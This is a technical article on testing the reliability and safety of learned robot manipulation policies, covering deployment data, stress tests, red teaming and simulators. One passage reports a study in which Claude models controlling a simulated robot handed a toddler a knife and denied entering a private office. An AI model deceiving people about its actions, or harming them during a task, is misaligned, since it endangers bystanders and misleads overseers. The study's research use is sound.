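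A flight control program may well be as reliable as its developers hope, but nobody can show this by running it. Neither paper argues that such systems are unsafe.

Whether a developer can test for rare failures depends on the failure rate the robot has to meet. A company with a few dozen robots can test for a rate of one hazardous event per 10,000 hours, though doing so is expensive. Most developers can't run enough hours to test for one per million. This is a main reason for leaving the strictest requirements to separate protective stops, which are simple enough to analyze part by part.

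### Adding justified prior belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and an analysis that starts with no opinion ignores that knowledge. Bayesian statistics can include it as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. But few engineers can honestly write one down, and at very low failure rates the answer may depend mostly on details of the prior that someone chose for convenience.

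Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, requires much less. The engineers state only what they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some target. A calculation then finds, among the priors that agree with this statement, the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Take the invented arm and its limit $b$ of one hazardous event per 10,000 hours. Before the test, its engineers have confidence $\theta$ that the true rate is at most $\varepsilon$, which is one per 100,000 hours. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the worst rate the statement allows. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $b$, where the claim is false but a long run without events is still as likely as possible. After $T$ hours without a hazardous event, the confidence that the claim holds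 is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon T} + (1-\theta)e^{-bT}}$$

For this to reach 95 percent, the test has to last

$$T = \frac{1}{b-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

With $\theta = 0.9$, that is about 8,300 hours, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three. With $\theta = 0.8$ it is 17,300 hours, and with $\theta = 0.5$ it is 32,700, so a weak prior saves no test time. The comparison is loose because the 95 percent is now a degree of belief rather than how often a method gives the right answer. If both rates are a hundred times lower, so the claim is one event per million hours, even the engineers who start at 90 percent need 830,000 hours, or 95 years for one robot running without a break.

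So the method's value depends almost entirely on the evidence for the 90 percent. That evidence has to be separate from the test hours, or the engineers would count the same hours twice. For conventional software, it could be a proof that the code meets its specification, or the record of very similar programs. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a learned policy, whose developers have no written specification to check it against. Physical facts seem more promising. If the arm's motors are too weak to injure anyone in most positions, engineers may have good reason to expect few hazardous events whatever the network does. But that expectation is about the robot as a whole, and it would still be justified if the policy were much worse.

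The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, that events are independent and that the test resembles the work. Even with a favorable prior, a single hazardous event can undermine the claim. If one happens in the first week, the engineers' odds of 9 to 1 fall to worse than even, because such an event is at least ten times as likely when the rate is just above the limit as when it is at or below their target.

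### After an update or a move

Each of these calculations applies to one version of a policy in one operating domain. But companies keep improving their policies, and they usually want to sell the robot to more than one customer.

Suppose the invented arm has worked for 30,000 hours without a hazardous event, which leaves 5 percent doubt about the safety claim made for it. Its developers then train the policy further on some difficult brackets, and they are 90 percent sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Their 10 percent doubt adds to the original 5 percent, so the total doubt about the new version can be as high as 15 percent, even though nobody has seen anything go wrong.

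With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one module, so some of the old evidence still counts. But further training can change a policy's behavior in any situation, including those the new demonstrations don't cover. Comparing the two versions directly doesn't save time, because at such low failure rates it takes at least as many hours as a new test. Developers can repeat the tests for ordinary failures within days, but they have to collect most of the evidence on rare failures again. A company that updates its policy every month may never collect enough hours on any single version.

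Moving a robot to a new site changes the situations it faces but not its network. Even a small change can sharply raise the failure rate. Suppose the invented arm fails on 5 picks in 1,000, and the new plant adds one bracket that the policy grasps only half the time. If that bracket makes up 5 percent of the picks, the failure rate rises to about 30 in 1,000. The old evidence about the other brackets may still hold, but only if the bins, cameras and lighting are also the same.

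Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed what robots can do in factories, homes and outdoor navigation. It found that developers rarely show that a robot's skills transfer to new objects and places, and it advises readers not to assume they do. Most demonstrations in the review show robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting. This can be acceptable in a warehouse, where the operator can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot and keep them that way.

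### What companies have published from real sites

The table shows what three much-discussed trials and deployments from 2025 and 2026 offer to someone who wants to estimate a failure rate.

| | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Helix 2.5 in 30 homes | Figure 02 at BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sorting metal brackets into containers | Tidying toys, folding towels, making beds | Loading sheet metal for welding |
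| Result | 96 percent success | 237 successes, or 56 percent | Over 90,000 parts loaded |
| Number of trials | Not disclosed | 420 | Attempts not reported |
| Duration | Not disclosed | Robot hours not reported | 11 months, over 1,250 hours |
| Success criterion | Not reported | Whole task, no partial credit | Goals for cycle time and placement accuracy |
| Human interventions | Not reported | Counted as failures, number not reported | A stated goal, number not reported |

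The task in the Mercedes-Benz pilot is close to that of the invented arm. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, takes metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the production line needs them and places each in the matching container. Google DeepMind supplies two models, one that keeps track of the workflow and one, the VLA Gemini Robotics 2.5, that moves the arms and hands. The November 2026 announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), presents the VLA as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. The pilot ran on active lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. But it was a proof of concept, and Google has not disclosed how long it lasted, how many trials it included or how fast the line moved, according to a Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

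Without a trial count, nobody can compute an interval around the 96 percent. It is also unclear what counts as one task. Suppose a container holds ten brackets and failures are independent. If 96 percent is the rate per bracket, only 66 percent of containers are complete and correct, so the robot spoils about one in three. If it is the rate per container, the robot spoils one in twenty-five and places about 99.6 percent of brackets correctly.

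Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training had improved the model considerably, and that its performance dropped only slightly when it moved from the laboratory to the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). This is encouraging, since many policies do much worse in a new place. But a slight drop in the success rate can mean a large rise in failures. For example, a robot whose success rate falls from 98 to 96 percent fails twice as often.

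The 96 percent also applies only to this task. In Google's results for the preceding model, Gemini Robotics 2, success varied widely between tasks on similar hardware. On an Apollo robot with five-fingered hands, the model succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent at screwing one in, and 32 percent at a task with a dustpan, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. For the new model, Google reports success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than before on more than 200 laboratory tasks. These gains are relative, so a doubling might be a rise from 45 to 90 percent or from 20 to 40.

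#### Figure's 30 homes

The best-documented of the three trials had the lowest success rate. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on a humanoid in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its engineers had collected no data in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the recordings used to teach the tasks. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that the robot had learned the three tasks from data recorded elsewhere. The test therefore measured transfer to new homes and objects, not the ability to learn a new chore.

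The living room counted as tidy only if the robot put all 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket. For the towel task, it had to fold four towels and put them away. For the bed, it had to bring both pillows and both corners of the duvet to the head end and spread the duvet flat. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the results, gives the time limits as one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to step in for safety, the testers stopped the trial and recorded a failure. For each task, they used one fixed checkpoint in all 30 homes and did not choose it by its results there, which avoids the bias of reporting the best of several. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

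The robot made 140 attempts at each task. It succeeded in 94 attempts at making the bed, 87 at folding towels and 56 at tidying toys, for a total of 237 in 420, or 56 percent. For comparison, Figure trained a second policy with the same design and task data, but without the large collection of recorded human behavior it had used to pretrain Helix 2.5. This policy succeeded in 35 of 420 attempts, or 8 percent, though Figure reports 9 percent in its text.

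The Wilson intervals for the two rates are 52 to 61 percent and 6 to 11 percent, so the human data almost certainly helped. But attempts in the same home are probably not independent, because they share furniture and lighting. With an average of 14 attempts per home and a correlation of 0.1 between those attempts, the interval for Helix 2.5 widens to between 49 and 63 percent, which doesn't change the conclusion.

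The low rate for toys shows how a strict criterion lowers the success rate on a long task. If the robot gets all 14 toys into the basket 40 percent of the time, and its success with each toy is independent of the others, its success rate per toy is about 94 percent. If Figure had published only the rate per toy, the result would have looked almost as good as the one from Mercedes-Benz. The 40 percent rate matters more to a customer who wants a tidy room, though one toy left under the sofa is a much smaller nuisance than a wrong bracket on a production line.

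The test is fairly clear evidence against deployment. Epoch AI suggests that a household robot might find a large market if it could fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability, and none of the three tasks comes near that. The test shows very little about safety, because the published accounts count safety interventions as failures without giving their number. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, released four hours of video from the homes, but viewers probably can't use it to count the interventions. Spread over 420 attempts, the video would be 34 seconds per attempt, which is too short for most of these tasks at normal speed.

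#### Figure at BMW

Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has the opposite strengths, since it lasted much longer than a typical trial and took place in regular production. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, its Figure 02 robots ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts over an 11-month deployment. Assembly Magazine (2025) says two robots were used. They took sheet metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot welded them. The deployment had targets for cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions.

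Figure's summary of the results lists hours, parts, cars and the estimated number of steps the robots walked, but no failures. Without the number of failed attempts, readers can't calculate a success rate from the 90,000 loaded parts. The published totals would fit a 99 percent success rate, which would mean about 900 failures, or one every 83 minutes, but they would also fit a 99.99 percent rate, which would mean nine failures in the whole deployment.

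Even if everything had gone well, 1,250 hours would be too few to tell us much about rare events. Figure's summary doesn't state whether any hazardous events occurred. If none did, the rate could still be as high as one in about 420 hours, by the rule of three. The deployment would have had to last 24 times as long without a hazardous event to support the invented arm's limit of one in 10,000 hours.

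Some failures in deployment also have nothing to do with the policy. Sacra's *figure ai*, a profile written for investors, describes the forearm and wrist electronics as a particular source of reliability lessons from the deployment at BMW. A short trial with a new robot is unlikely to reveal how its wrists hold up after a thousand hours, and long deployments can test this much better than laboratories can.

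The earlier 1,250 hours at BMW are evidence that Figure can keep robots running in a factory, but not much more, because both the robot and the task have since changed. Figure retired the Figure 02 robots after that deployment. *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (Boeriu, 2026) reports that their successor, Figure 03, took over parts sequencing in the plant's logistics area in June 2026.

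The new deployment could produce far better evidence. According to Sacra, the plant has 40 Figure 03 robots. If each worked one ten-hour shift every weekday, together they would log 2,000 hours a week. If Figure left the policy unchanged, it would accumulate 30,000 hours in 15 weeks and three million in about 29 years.

### Interventions per hour and time between failures

Two numbers would make such deployments much easier to judge. The intervention rate is the number of times a person had to step in per hour of operation. The mean time between failures is the hours of operation divided by the number of failures.

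The failure rate and the intervention rate can differ widely. The invented arm with a 96 percent success rate fails five times an hour, so its mean time between failures is 12 minutes. If it recovers from nine in ten failures without help, for instance by retrying a missed grasp, it needs a person only once every two hours. One worker could then look after 20 such arms, intervening about ten times an hour. The intervention rate is the better guide to staffing, while the failure rate shows how much work the arm loses or repeats.

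Both numbers need definitions before anyone can compare them across companies. With the same policy, a cautious supervisor who stops the robot at every odd movement will record more interventions than a relaxed one. A company may not count remote corrections, although they are interventions just as much as corrections made in person. The numbers also depend on whether the clock keeps running while the robot waits for help. An average also hides clusters. Sixteen interventions in the first hour after a new delivery of parts, followed by seven hours with none, give the same rate as one every half hour but need very different staffing.

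None of the operators discussed here has published an intervention rate or a mean time between failures, even for warehouse picking, the most mature use of such robots. Epoch AI puts the reliability of warehouse deployments at over 99 percent and possibly 99.9, but its source is interviews with roboticists. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that Epoch AI gives as an example, calls for a person when it can't handle an item, so Amazon could presumably count those calls. Epoch AI also reports a claimed reliability of 99 percent for humanoids that plug in connectors for the battery maker CATL. Figure's parcel-sorting robot achieved about 95 percent in an uncut demonstration, which is more informative than an edited clip but lasted only an hour.

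Companies may have commercial reasons to keep these numbers private, and a customer negotiating a contract may get to see them. Publishing them would take little effort. Figure had a goal for interventions at BMW, so it presumably counted them. If it had reported 25 interventions in the 1,250 hours, for example, readers could calculate a rate of one every 50 hours, with a 95 percent interval from one every 34 hours to one every 77 hours.

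## Stress tests, simulators and video models in place of robot trials

A stress test can show which changes in the workplace would sharply lower a policy's success rate, which an average over normal working conditions doesn't reveal. Testers change one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction, and measure how far the success rate falls. For the invented arm, they could measure the success rate with the camera in its usual place, then tilt the camera by two degrees and run the policy again from the same arrangements of brackets. If they repeat this at five and ten degrees, they learn roughly how much tilt the policy tolerates and can state that limit in the operating domain.

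Thorough stress testing on a real robot takes a long time. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, testers need about 280 rollouts per condition to detect a drop in success rate from 96 to 90 percent. Testing seven kinds of change at three sizes each, plus the baseline, would take over 6,000 rollouts, or more than 100 hours at one minute each. Most large stress tests therefore run in simulators, which calculate the physics and generate the camera images.

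### What happens when the scene changes

The steep falls in success mentioned at the start come from two 2025 benchmarks that modify LIBERO. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's standard test uses the same tasks as training, with the objects starting in only very slightly different positions. A policy can therefore score well by repeating motions it has memorized.

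Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings, and ran 50 rollouts per task with OpenVLA, π0 and π0's successor π0.5. When the objects started elsewhere, π0.5 still succeeded 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks, while the other two never succeeded. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4.

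Individual rollouts suggest why. When the testers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they put alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, it made nearly the same motion as before.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of π0 and two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA. One version uses a wrist camera and a fixed camera, and the other uses only the fixed camera.

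| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

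A wrist camera apparently helps a lot when the fixed camera moves or the light changes, because its close-up view stays much the same. Three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of rollouts when the fixed camera showed only black. The wrist camera doesn't help when the arm starts in an unusual pose.

A small drop in success under a stress test can be misleading. The policies seemed to cope fairly well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, and on one group of tasks its success rate hardly changed. When they then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell to almost zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The policy had tolerated new wording because it was largely ignoring the instructions. A stress test that varies the instructions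 therefore needs some cases in which the correct behavior changes. If the invented arm takes written instructions, its testers could tell it to leave one type of bracket in the bin.

The results also depend on how large a change the testers choose. π0 succeeded 70 percent of the time under the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus and never under the position changes in LIBERO-PRO. Part of the reason is that the LIBERO-Plus figure also covers scenes with added clutter, which hardly affected π0. The camera changes in LIBERO-Plus include doubling the camera's distance and moving it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. An accidental bump would not move a bolted camera that far, so the low success rates under these changes are weak evidence of how a policy would perform with a slightly bumped mount.

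Testing one change at a time also tends to make a policy look more robust than it is. Suppose new lighting alone cuts the invented arm's success rate from 96 to 90 percent, and a fuller bin alone cuts it from 96 to 88. If the effects were independent, the success rate under both would be $0.96 \times \frac{90}{96} \times \frac{88}{96}$, or 82.5 percent. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts per condition, and found that success was consistently lower than it would be if the effects were independent. Tests should probably include combinations that occur at work, such as the night shift's lighting and a freshly filled bin.

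Newer policies do much better. The best of the ten policies in the 2025 study succeeded on 69.6 percent of the 10,030 tasks in the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for its own policy and 85.7 percent for π0.5. Its policy succeeded 96.2 percent of the time when the arm started in an unusual pose, the worst case for many of the older policies, but changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult. The policy succeeds on 98.2 percent of the original tasks, so the benchmark's changes raise its failure rate almost sevenfold, from 1.8 to 12.2 percent.

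An overall score also hides which changes a policy can tolerate. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a new training method with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, with one rollout per task. With one pretrained network, only the new method succeeded on 71 of the tasks with a moved camera, and only the baseline succeeded on 9. With another pretrained network, those counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be chance, and the clearest gain came on tasks with a changed starting pose. A company whose cameras sometimes get bumped would want to see the moved-camera results separately. It would also want each drop in success measured against the policy's own undisturbed success rate in the same test software, as *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) does, because published baselines come from different setups.

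Developers can also train on altered scenes. Fei and colleagues did this with over 20,000 simulated recordings, and success with moved cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but success with unusual starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. Once a kind of change is in the training data, a good result on it is weaker evidence of how the policy would handle changes nobody thought of, so it makes sense to keep a few kinds of change out of training and use them only for testing.

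### Searching for failures

Stress tests cover a list of changes chosen beforehand. In red teaming, people or programs search for situations in which the policy fails, then try more situations like those. This finds weaknesses much faster than random sampling, but the policy's failure rate in these trials mostly reflects how good the search is.

To get a failure rate at work from such tests, the testers have to weight each situation by how often it occurs:

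$$p = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the policy's failure rate in situation $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of deployment tasks that involve that situation. Suppose a red team runs 500 picks on the hypothetical arm, mostly with brackets it expects to be difficult.

| Situation | Share at work | Test picks | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket lies free | 95 percent | 100 | 1 | 1 percent |
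| Brackets hooked together | 4 percent | 200 | 50 | 25 percent |
| Bracket on edge in a corner | 1 percent | 200 | 120 | 60 percent |

The arm failed in 171 of 500 picks, or 34 percent. The weighted failure rate is $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 0.25 + 0.01 \times 0.60 = 0.0255$, which gives about 26 failures in a shift of 1,000 picks, compared with 342 at the unweighted rate.

Even the weighted figure is uncertain, because the red team spent few trials on the common case. One failure in 100 picks is consistent with a failure rate from 0.2 to 5.4 percent, so free brackets alone could account for 2 to 52 failures a shift. The shares at work also have to be estimated, for example from a few days of camera images of the bin. If a program keeps altering the scene until the policy fails, the failures it finds are worth fixing but can't yield a rate, because nobody can say what share of work the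 final scenes represent.

Weighting can make rare events much easier to test. Supporting the invented arm's safety limit takes 30,000 hours of production, but a forearm is in the bin for only 1 percent of that time, or 300 hours. Testers could instead run the arm for 300 hours with a dummy forearm in the bin. This works only for that hazard, and only if the dummy moves roughly the way workers' arms do.

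### Checking a simulator against the robot

A simulator can mislead testers because its images differ from real ones and its physics only approximates friction and contact. To find out how much this matters, testers run several policies both in the simulator and on the robot and compare the success rates.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, an influential early set of simulated copies of real test scenes. Over six checkpoints, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.924, where 1 would mean that the two rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Predicting real success from the policies' action error on recordings gave an average correlation of only 0.308, with the sign reversed so that a smaller error counted as better. Six checkpoints are too few for a precise estimate, since the standard 95 percent interval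 for a single correlation of 0.924 from six pairs runs from 0.45 to 0.99.

A simulator that agrees well with real trials in one set of scenes may not do so in others. *AutoEval* (2025) introduced a system that runs and scores trials on a real arm without human help. It compared this system with the SIMPLER simulator, using an existing simulated sink and a newly built simulated drawer. The automated trials closely matched human-run evaluations, while SIMPLER and action error matched them less well.

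Correlation also has a weakness that matters when a team chooses between good candidates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that it can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly. SIMPLER's developers therefore proposed another measure, the mean maximum rank violation. For every pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, it takes the difference between their real success rates $R$. It then averages the worst such error for each of the $n$ policies:

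$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\bigl|R_i - R_j\bigr|\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\,]$$

Suppose three versions of the invented arm's policy really succeed 98, 96 and 80 percent of the time. A simulator that predicts 60, 62 and 40 percent swaps the two best versions, but they are almost equally good, so its rank violation is only 0.013. A second simulator that predicts 97, 79 and 81 percent ranks the 80 percent version above the 96 percent one, so its rank violation is 0.107. The first simulator is therefore the better choice for picking a version, but it would predict 400 failures a shift for the best version, when the real number is 20. Its predictions still have a 0.98 correlation with the real rates, because correlation ignores a constant offset or a change of scale.

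So neither measure shows whether a simulated success rate can stand in for a real one, and interpreting a published correlation also requires knowing which results it pools. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, pools 16 combinations of training method and task. If some tasks are easy in both the simulator and the real world, and others are hard in both, the pooled correlation can be high even if the simulated results don't distinguish the methods on any one task. The benchmark also reports rank violations for each task, which would reveal this.

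### Video models as simulators

A conventional simulator needs a three-dimensional model of every object, including its weight and friction, and making the simulated images match a real workplace can take months. A video model learns from many videos how scenes tend to change, and can generate images of new scenes.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tests robot policies in generated video. The team further trained its video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings so that it generates the next images from the current ones and the planned positions of the robot's arms. A simulated rollout starts with one real image from each of four cameras. The policy computes a second of motion, the video model generates the images that would follow, and the policy uses those to compute its next motion. This repeats for eight seconds of simulated motion.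 People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

The team used a video model to compare eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran the same combinations on real robots. The video model ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

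The method also worked for altered scenes. An image editor added a colored cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to the picture from the overhead camera, and a second video model generated the other three camera views. To check the predictions, the team rebuilt these scenes with real objects. For the best version of the policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation 0.86, although the predicted rates were again too low. With unfamiliar target objects, all versions did so badly that they were hard to tell apart. The videos suggested that one reason was confusion about which object to pick up. A robot asked to put a pink brush in a bowl went for a banana, much as OpenVLA-OFT had fetched the wrong groceries.

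The same system can be used for predictive red teaming, looking for failures in predicted scenes before anyone stages them. The team used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to screen invented scenes and requests. They kept only those that contained a hazard, such as a knife or a full glass, and in which safe behavior depended on both the picture and the request. "Pick up the bottle" qualifies if there are several bottles and one of them is dangerous. They left out plainly unsafe requests, like pouring bleach on electronics, because a filter can reject them without a rollout. When the policy acted in the generated scenes, some rollouts showed potentially unsafe behavior, and the team reproduced examples on a real robot.

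This is a sensible use of video models, because staging such scenes with real knives and people would be dangerous. The tests can identify weaknesses to fix, but they can't establish the rate of hazardous events, because nobody knows how often such scenes occur in deployment and the video model's errors affect every prediction.

Video models have particular difficulty with contact. Gao and colleagues observe that an image can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain. Even if a generated video shows the example arm lifting an oily bracket, the bracket may slip in a real trial. The rollouts are also short. An eight-second rollout would cover less than a third of the time the arm has for one pick.

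### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

If a simulator's success rates are consistently too low, testers can measure the error and correct for it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called prediction-powered inference. Testers draw $M$ starting conditions at random from the operating domain and run all of them in the simulator. They choose $n$ of these at random and run them on the robot as well. The estimate of the real success rate is

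$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

where $f$ is the result in the simulator and $Y$ the result on the robot. The first term is the simulated success rate, and the second is the average gap between real and simulated results on the paired trials.

Suppose the invented arm succeeds on 88 percent of 2,000 simulated picks. On the 100 picks that the testers repeat on the robot, the real arm succeeds 95 times and the simulated one 87 times. Adding this gap of 8 percentage points to the 88 percent gives an estimate of 96 percent for the real arm. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, and a bad simulator only makes it less precise.

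Whether the method saves any robot trials depends on the paired results. With many simulated runs, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the gap, and the variance of the estimate is about $\text{Var}(Y - f)/n$. Without a simulator it would be $\text{Var}(Y)/n$. The simulator therefore helps only if the gap varies less from trial to trial than the real results do. If real and simulated results vary equally, with correlation $\rho$ between them, then

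$$\text{Var}(Y - f) = 2\,(1-\rho)\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

and $\rho$ has to be above 0.5. This correlation runs across starting conditions for a single policy, whereas SIMPLER's 0.924 runs across policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still be unable to predict which brackets a given policy will drop.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored progress from 0 to 1. To make the simulated scores steadier, they averaged them over many slightly different starting positions. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested it on the other objects. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and up to 700 additional simulated objects, the average width of the 90 percent interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The method used over 25 percent fewer robot trials than robot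 testing alone would have needed to reach that width.

For a version of π0 fine-tuned on seven objects, the results depended on which starting positions of the objects were included. With four positions, the correlation between simulator and robot results was 0.59, and the method saved over 20 percent of the robot trials. Leaving out one position, which was difficult both on the robot and in the simulator, lowered the correlation to about −0.05 and eliminated the saving. The simulator had apparently succeeded mostly in predicting that this position was harder than the others. It couldn't predict the small differences in real performance among the three easier ones.

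Adding simulated runs narrows the interval only up to a limit. When Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated runs to 50,000 by reusing objects, the interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the 60 paired trials.

The method is also likely to be least useful for the policies closest to deployment. Suppose the invented arm fails on 1 percent of real picks, while the simulated arm fails on 10 percent, including every pick on which the real one fails. The simulator's false failures give the gap about eight times the variance of the real results (0.082 compared with 0.0099), so a team using the formula would need about eight times as many robot trials as it would without a simulator. Giving the simulated results less weight would avoid this, but even the best weight would save only about 9 percent of the trials. Moderately accurate failure predictions are enough for a policy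 that succeeds half the time, but for one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, the simulator has to be right about nearly every pick.

### From written answers to a simulated robot

Some robots use a general-purpose model to decide what the policy should do next, like the one that tracked the workflow in the Mercedes-Benz pilot. The easiest way to test such a model is to describe a situation in writing and ask what it would do.

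*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026), a December study from Anthropic's fellows program, tested how well such answers predict behavior. It presented five Claude models with six everyday situations, both as written hypotheticals and as tasks in which they controlled a simulated robot. The models' written answers were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless, but the models often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

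The written test measured whether the models can recognize a harmful action once someone has described it. A robot controller also has to identify the knife in its gripper from camera images, whereas the written description supplies that information. The same problem could affect any test that gives the robot's software cleaner information than it will have once deployed.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, and they say the results are not real-world rates. A result of 30 in 100 has a 95 percent interval of 22 to 40 percent, but that interval describes only repetitions of the one simulated scene. Estimating how often a household robot would hand a child a knife requires knowing how often it gets such a request with a child and a knife nearby, and how closely the simulated robot's behavior matches a real one's.

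## Training and validation metrics as predictors of success

A good training or validation score shows that a policy has learned from its data, but it is weak evidence that the robot will succeed. Developers would like to judge policies by these scores, which training software can compute from recordings, because robot trials are slow and simulators take work to build. Scoring a small policy on 25 recorded demonstrations takes about three minutes, and nobody has to reset a scene. If the scores predicted success on the robot, a team could use them to choose between versions and skip most of the trials.

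### Loss and hold-out action error

Training loss is the quantity that training reduces, computed on the demonstrations the network learns from. A large network can reach a low training loss by memorizing those demonstrations, so engineers keep some others, called the hold-out, out of training. The validation loss is the same quantity computed on the hold-out.

The loss measures different things for different types of policy. For ACT, it is the difference between the policy's motions and the demonstrator's. For a diffusion policy, it is the error in estimating the noise added to a demonstrated action chunk, and for flow matching, it is the error in the predicted direction. These losses have no common scale, so comparing ACT's loss with a diffusion policy's is meaningless.

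Hold-out action error makes a comparison possible, at least roughly. Engineers run each network as they would on the robot and compare its final output with what the demonstrator did. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, uses the formula

$$\text{action error} = \frac{\sum_{t,k,j} \lvert \hat{a}_{tkj} - a_{tkj} \rvert}{N \times H \times J}$$

where the sum runs over $N$ recorded moments $t$, the $H$ motions $k$ that the robot would execute before taking new images, and $J$ joints $j$. The policy's value for a joint is $\hat{a}$ and the demonstrator's is $a$.

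Because this is an average, it can hide large, brief errors. An error of 2 degrees could mean that every joint is always off by 2 degrees, or that the joints are off by 1 degree for 95 percent of the recording and by 21 degrees during the grasp. The formula also penalizes a policy for going around an obstacle on the left when the demonstrator went right. The error tends to grow with $H$ because motions further in the future are harder to predict.

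Researchers have known for years that training and validation metrics can be misleading. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) saved checkpoints throughout training and ran each one in 50 simulated rollouts. On a task where the robot put a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded 80.7 percent of the time, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7 percent of the time. On a two-armed task with a hammer, the figures were 64.0 and 0.7 percent. Picking the best of many checkpoints overstates its success rate a little, but not enough to explain gaps this large. The validation loss reached its minimum early in training, and success kept rising long afterwards.

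### Four policies and 930 rollouts

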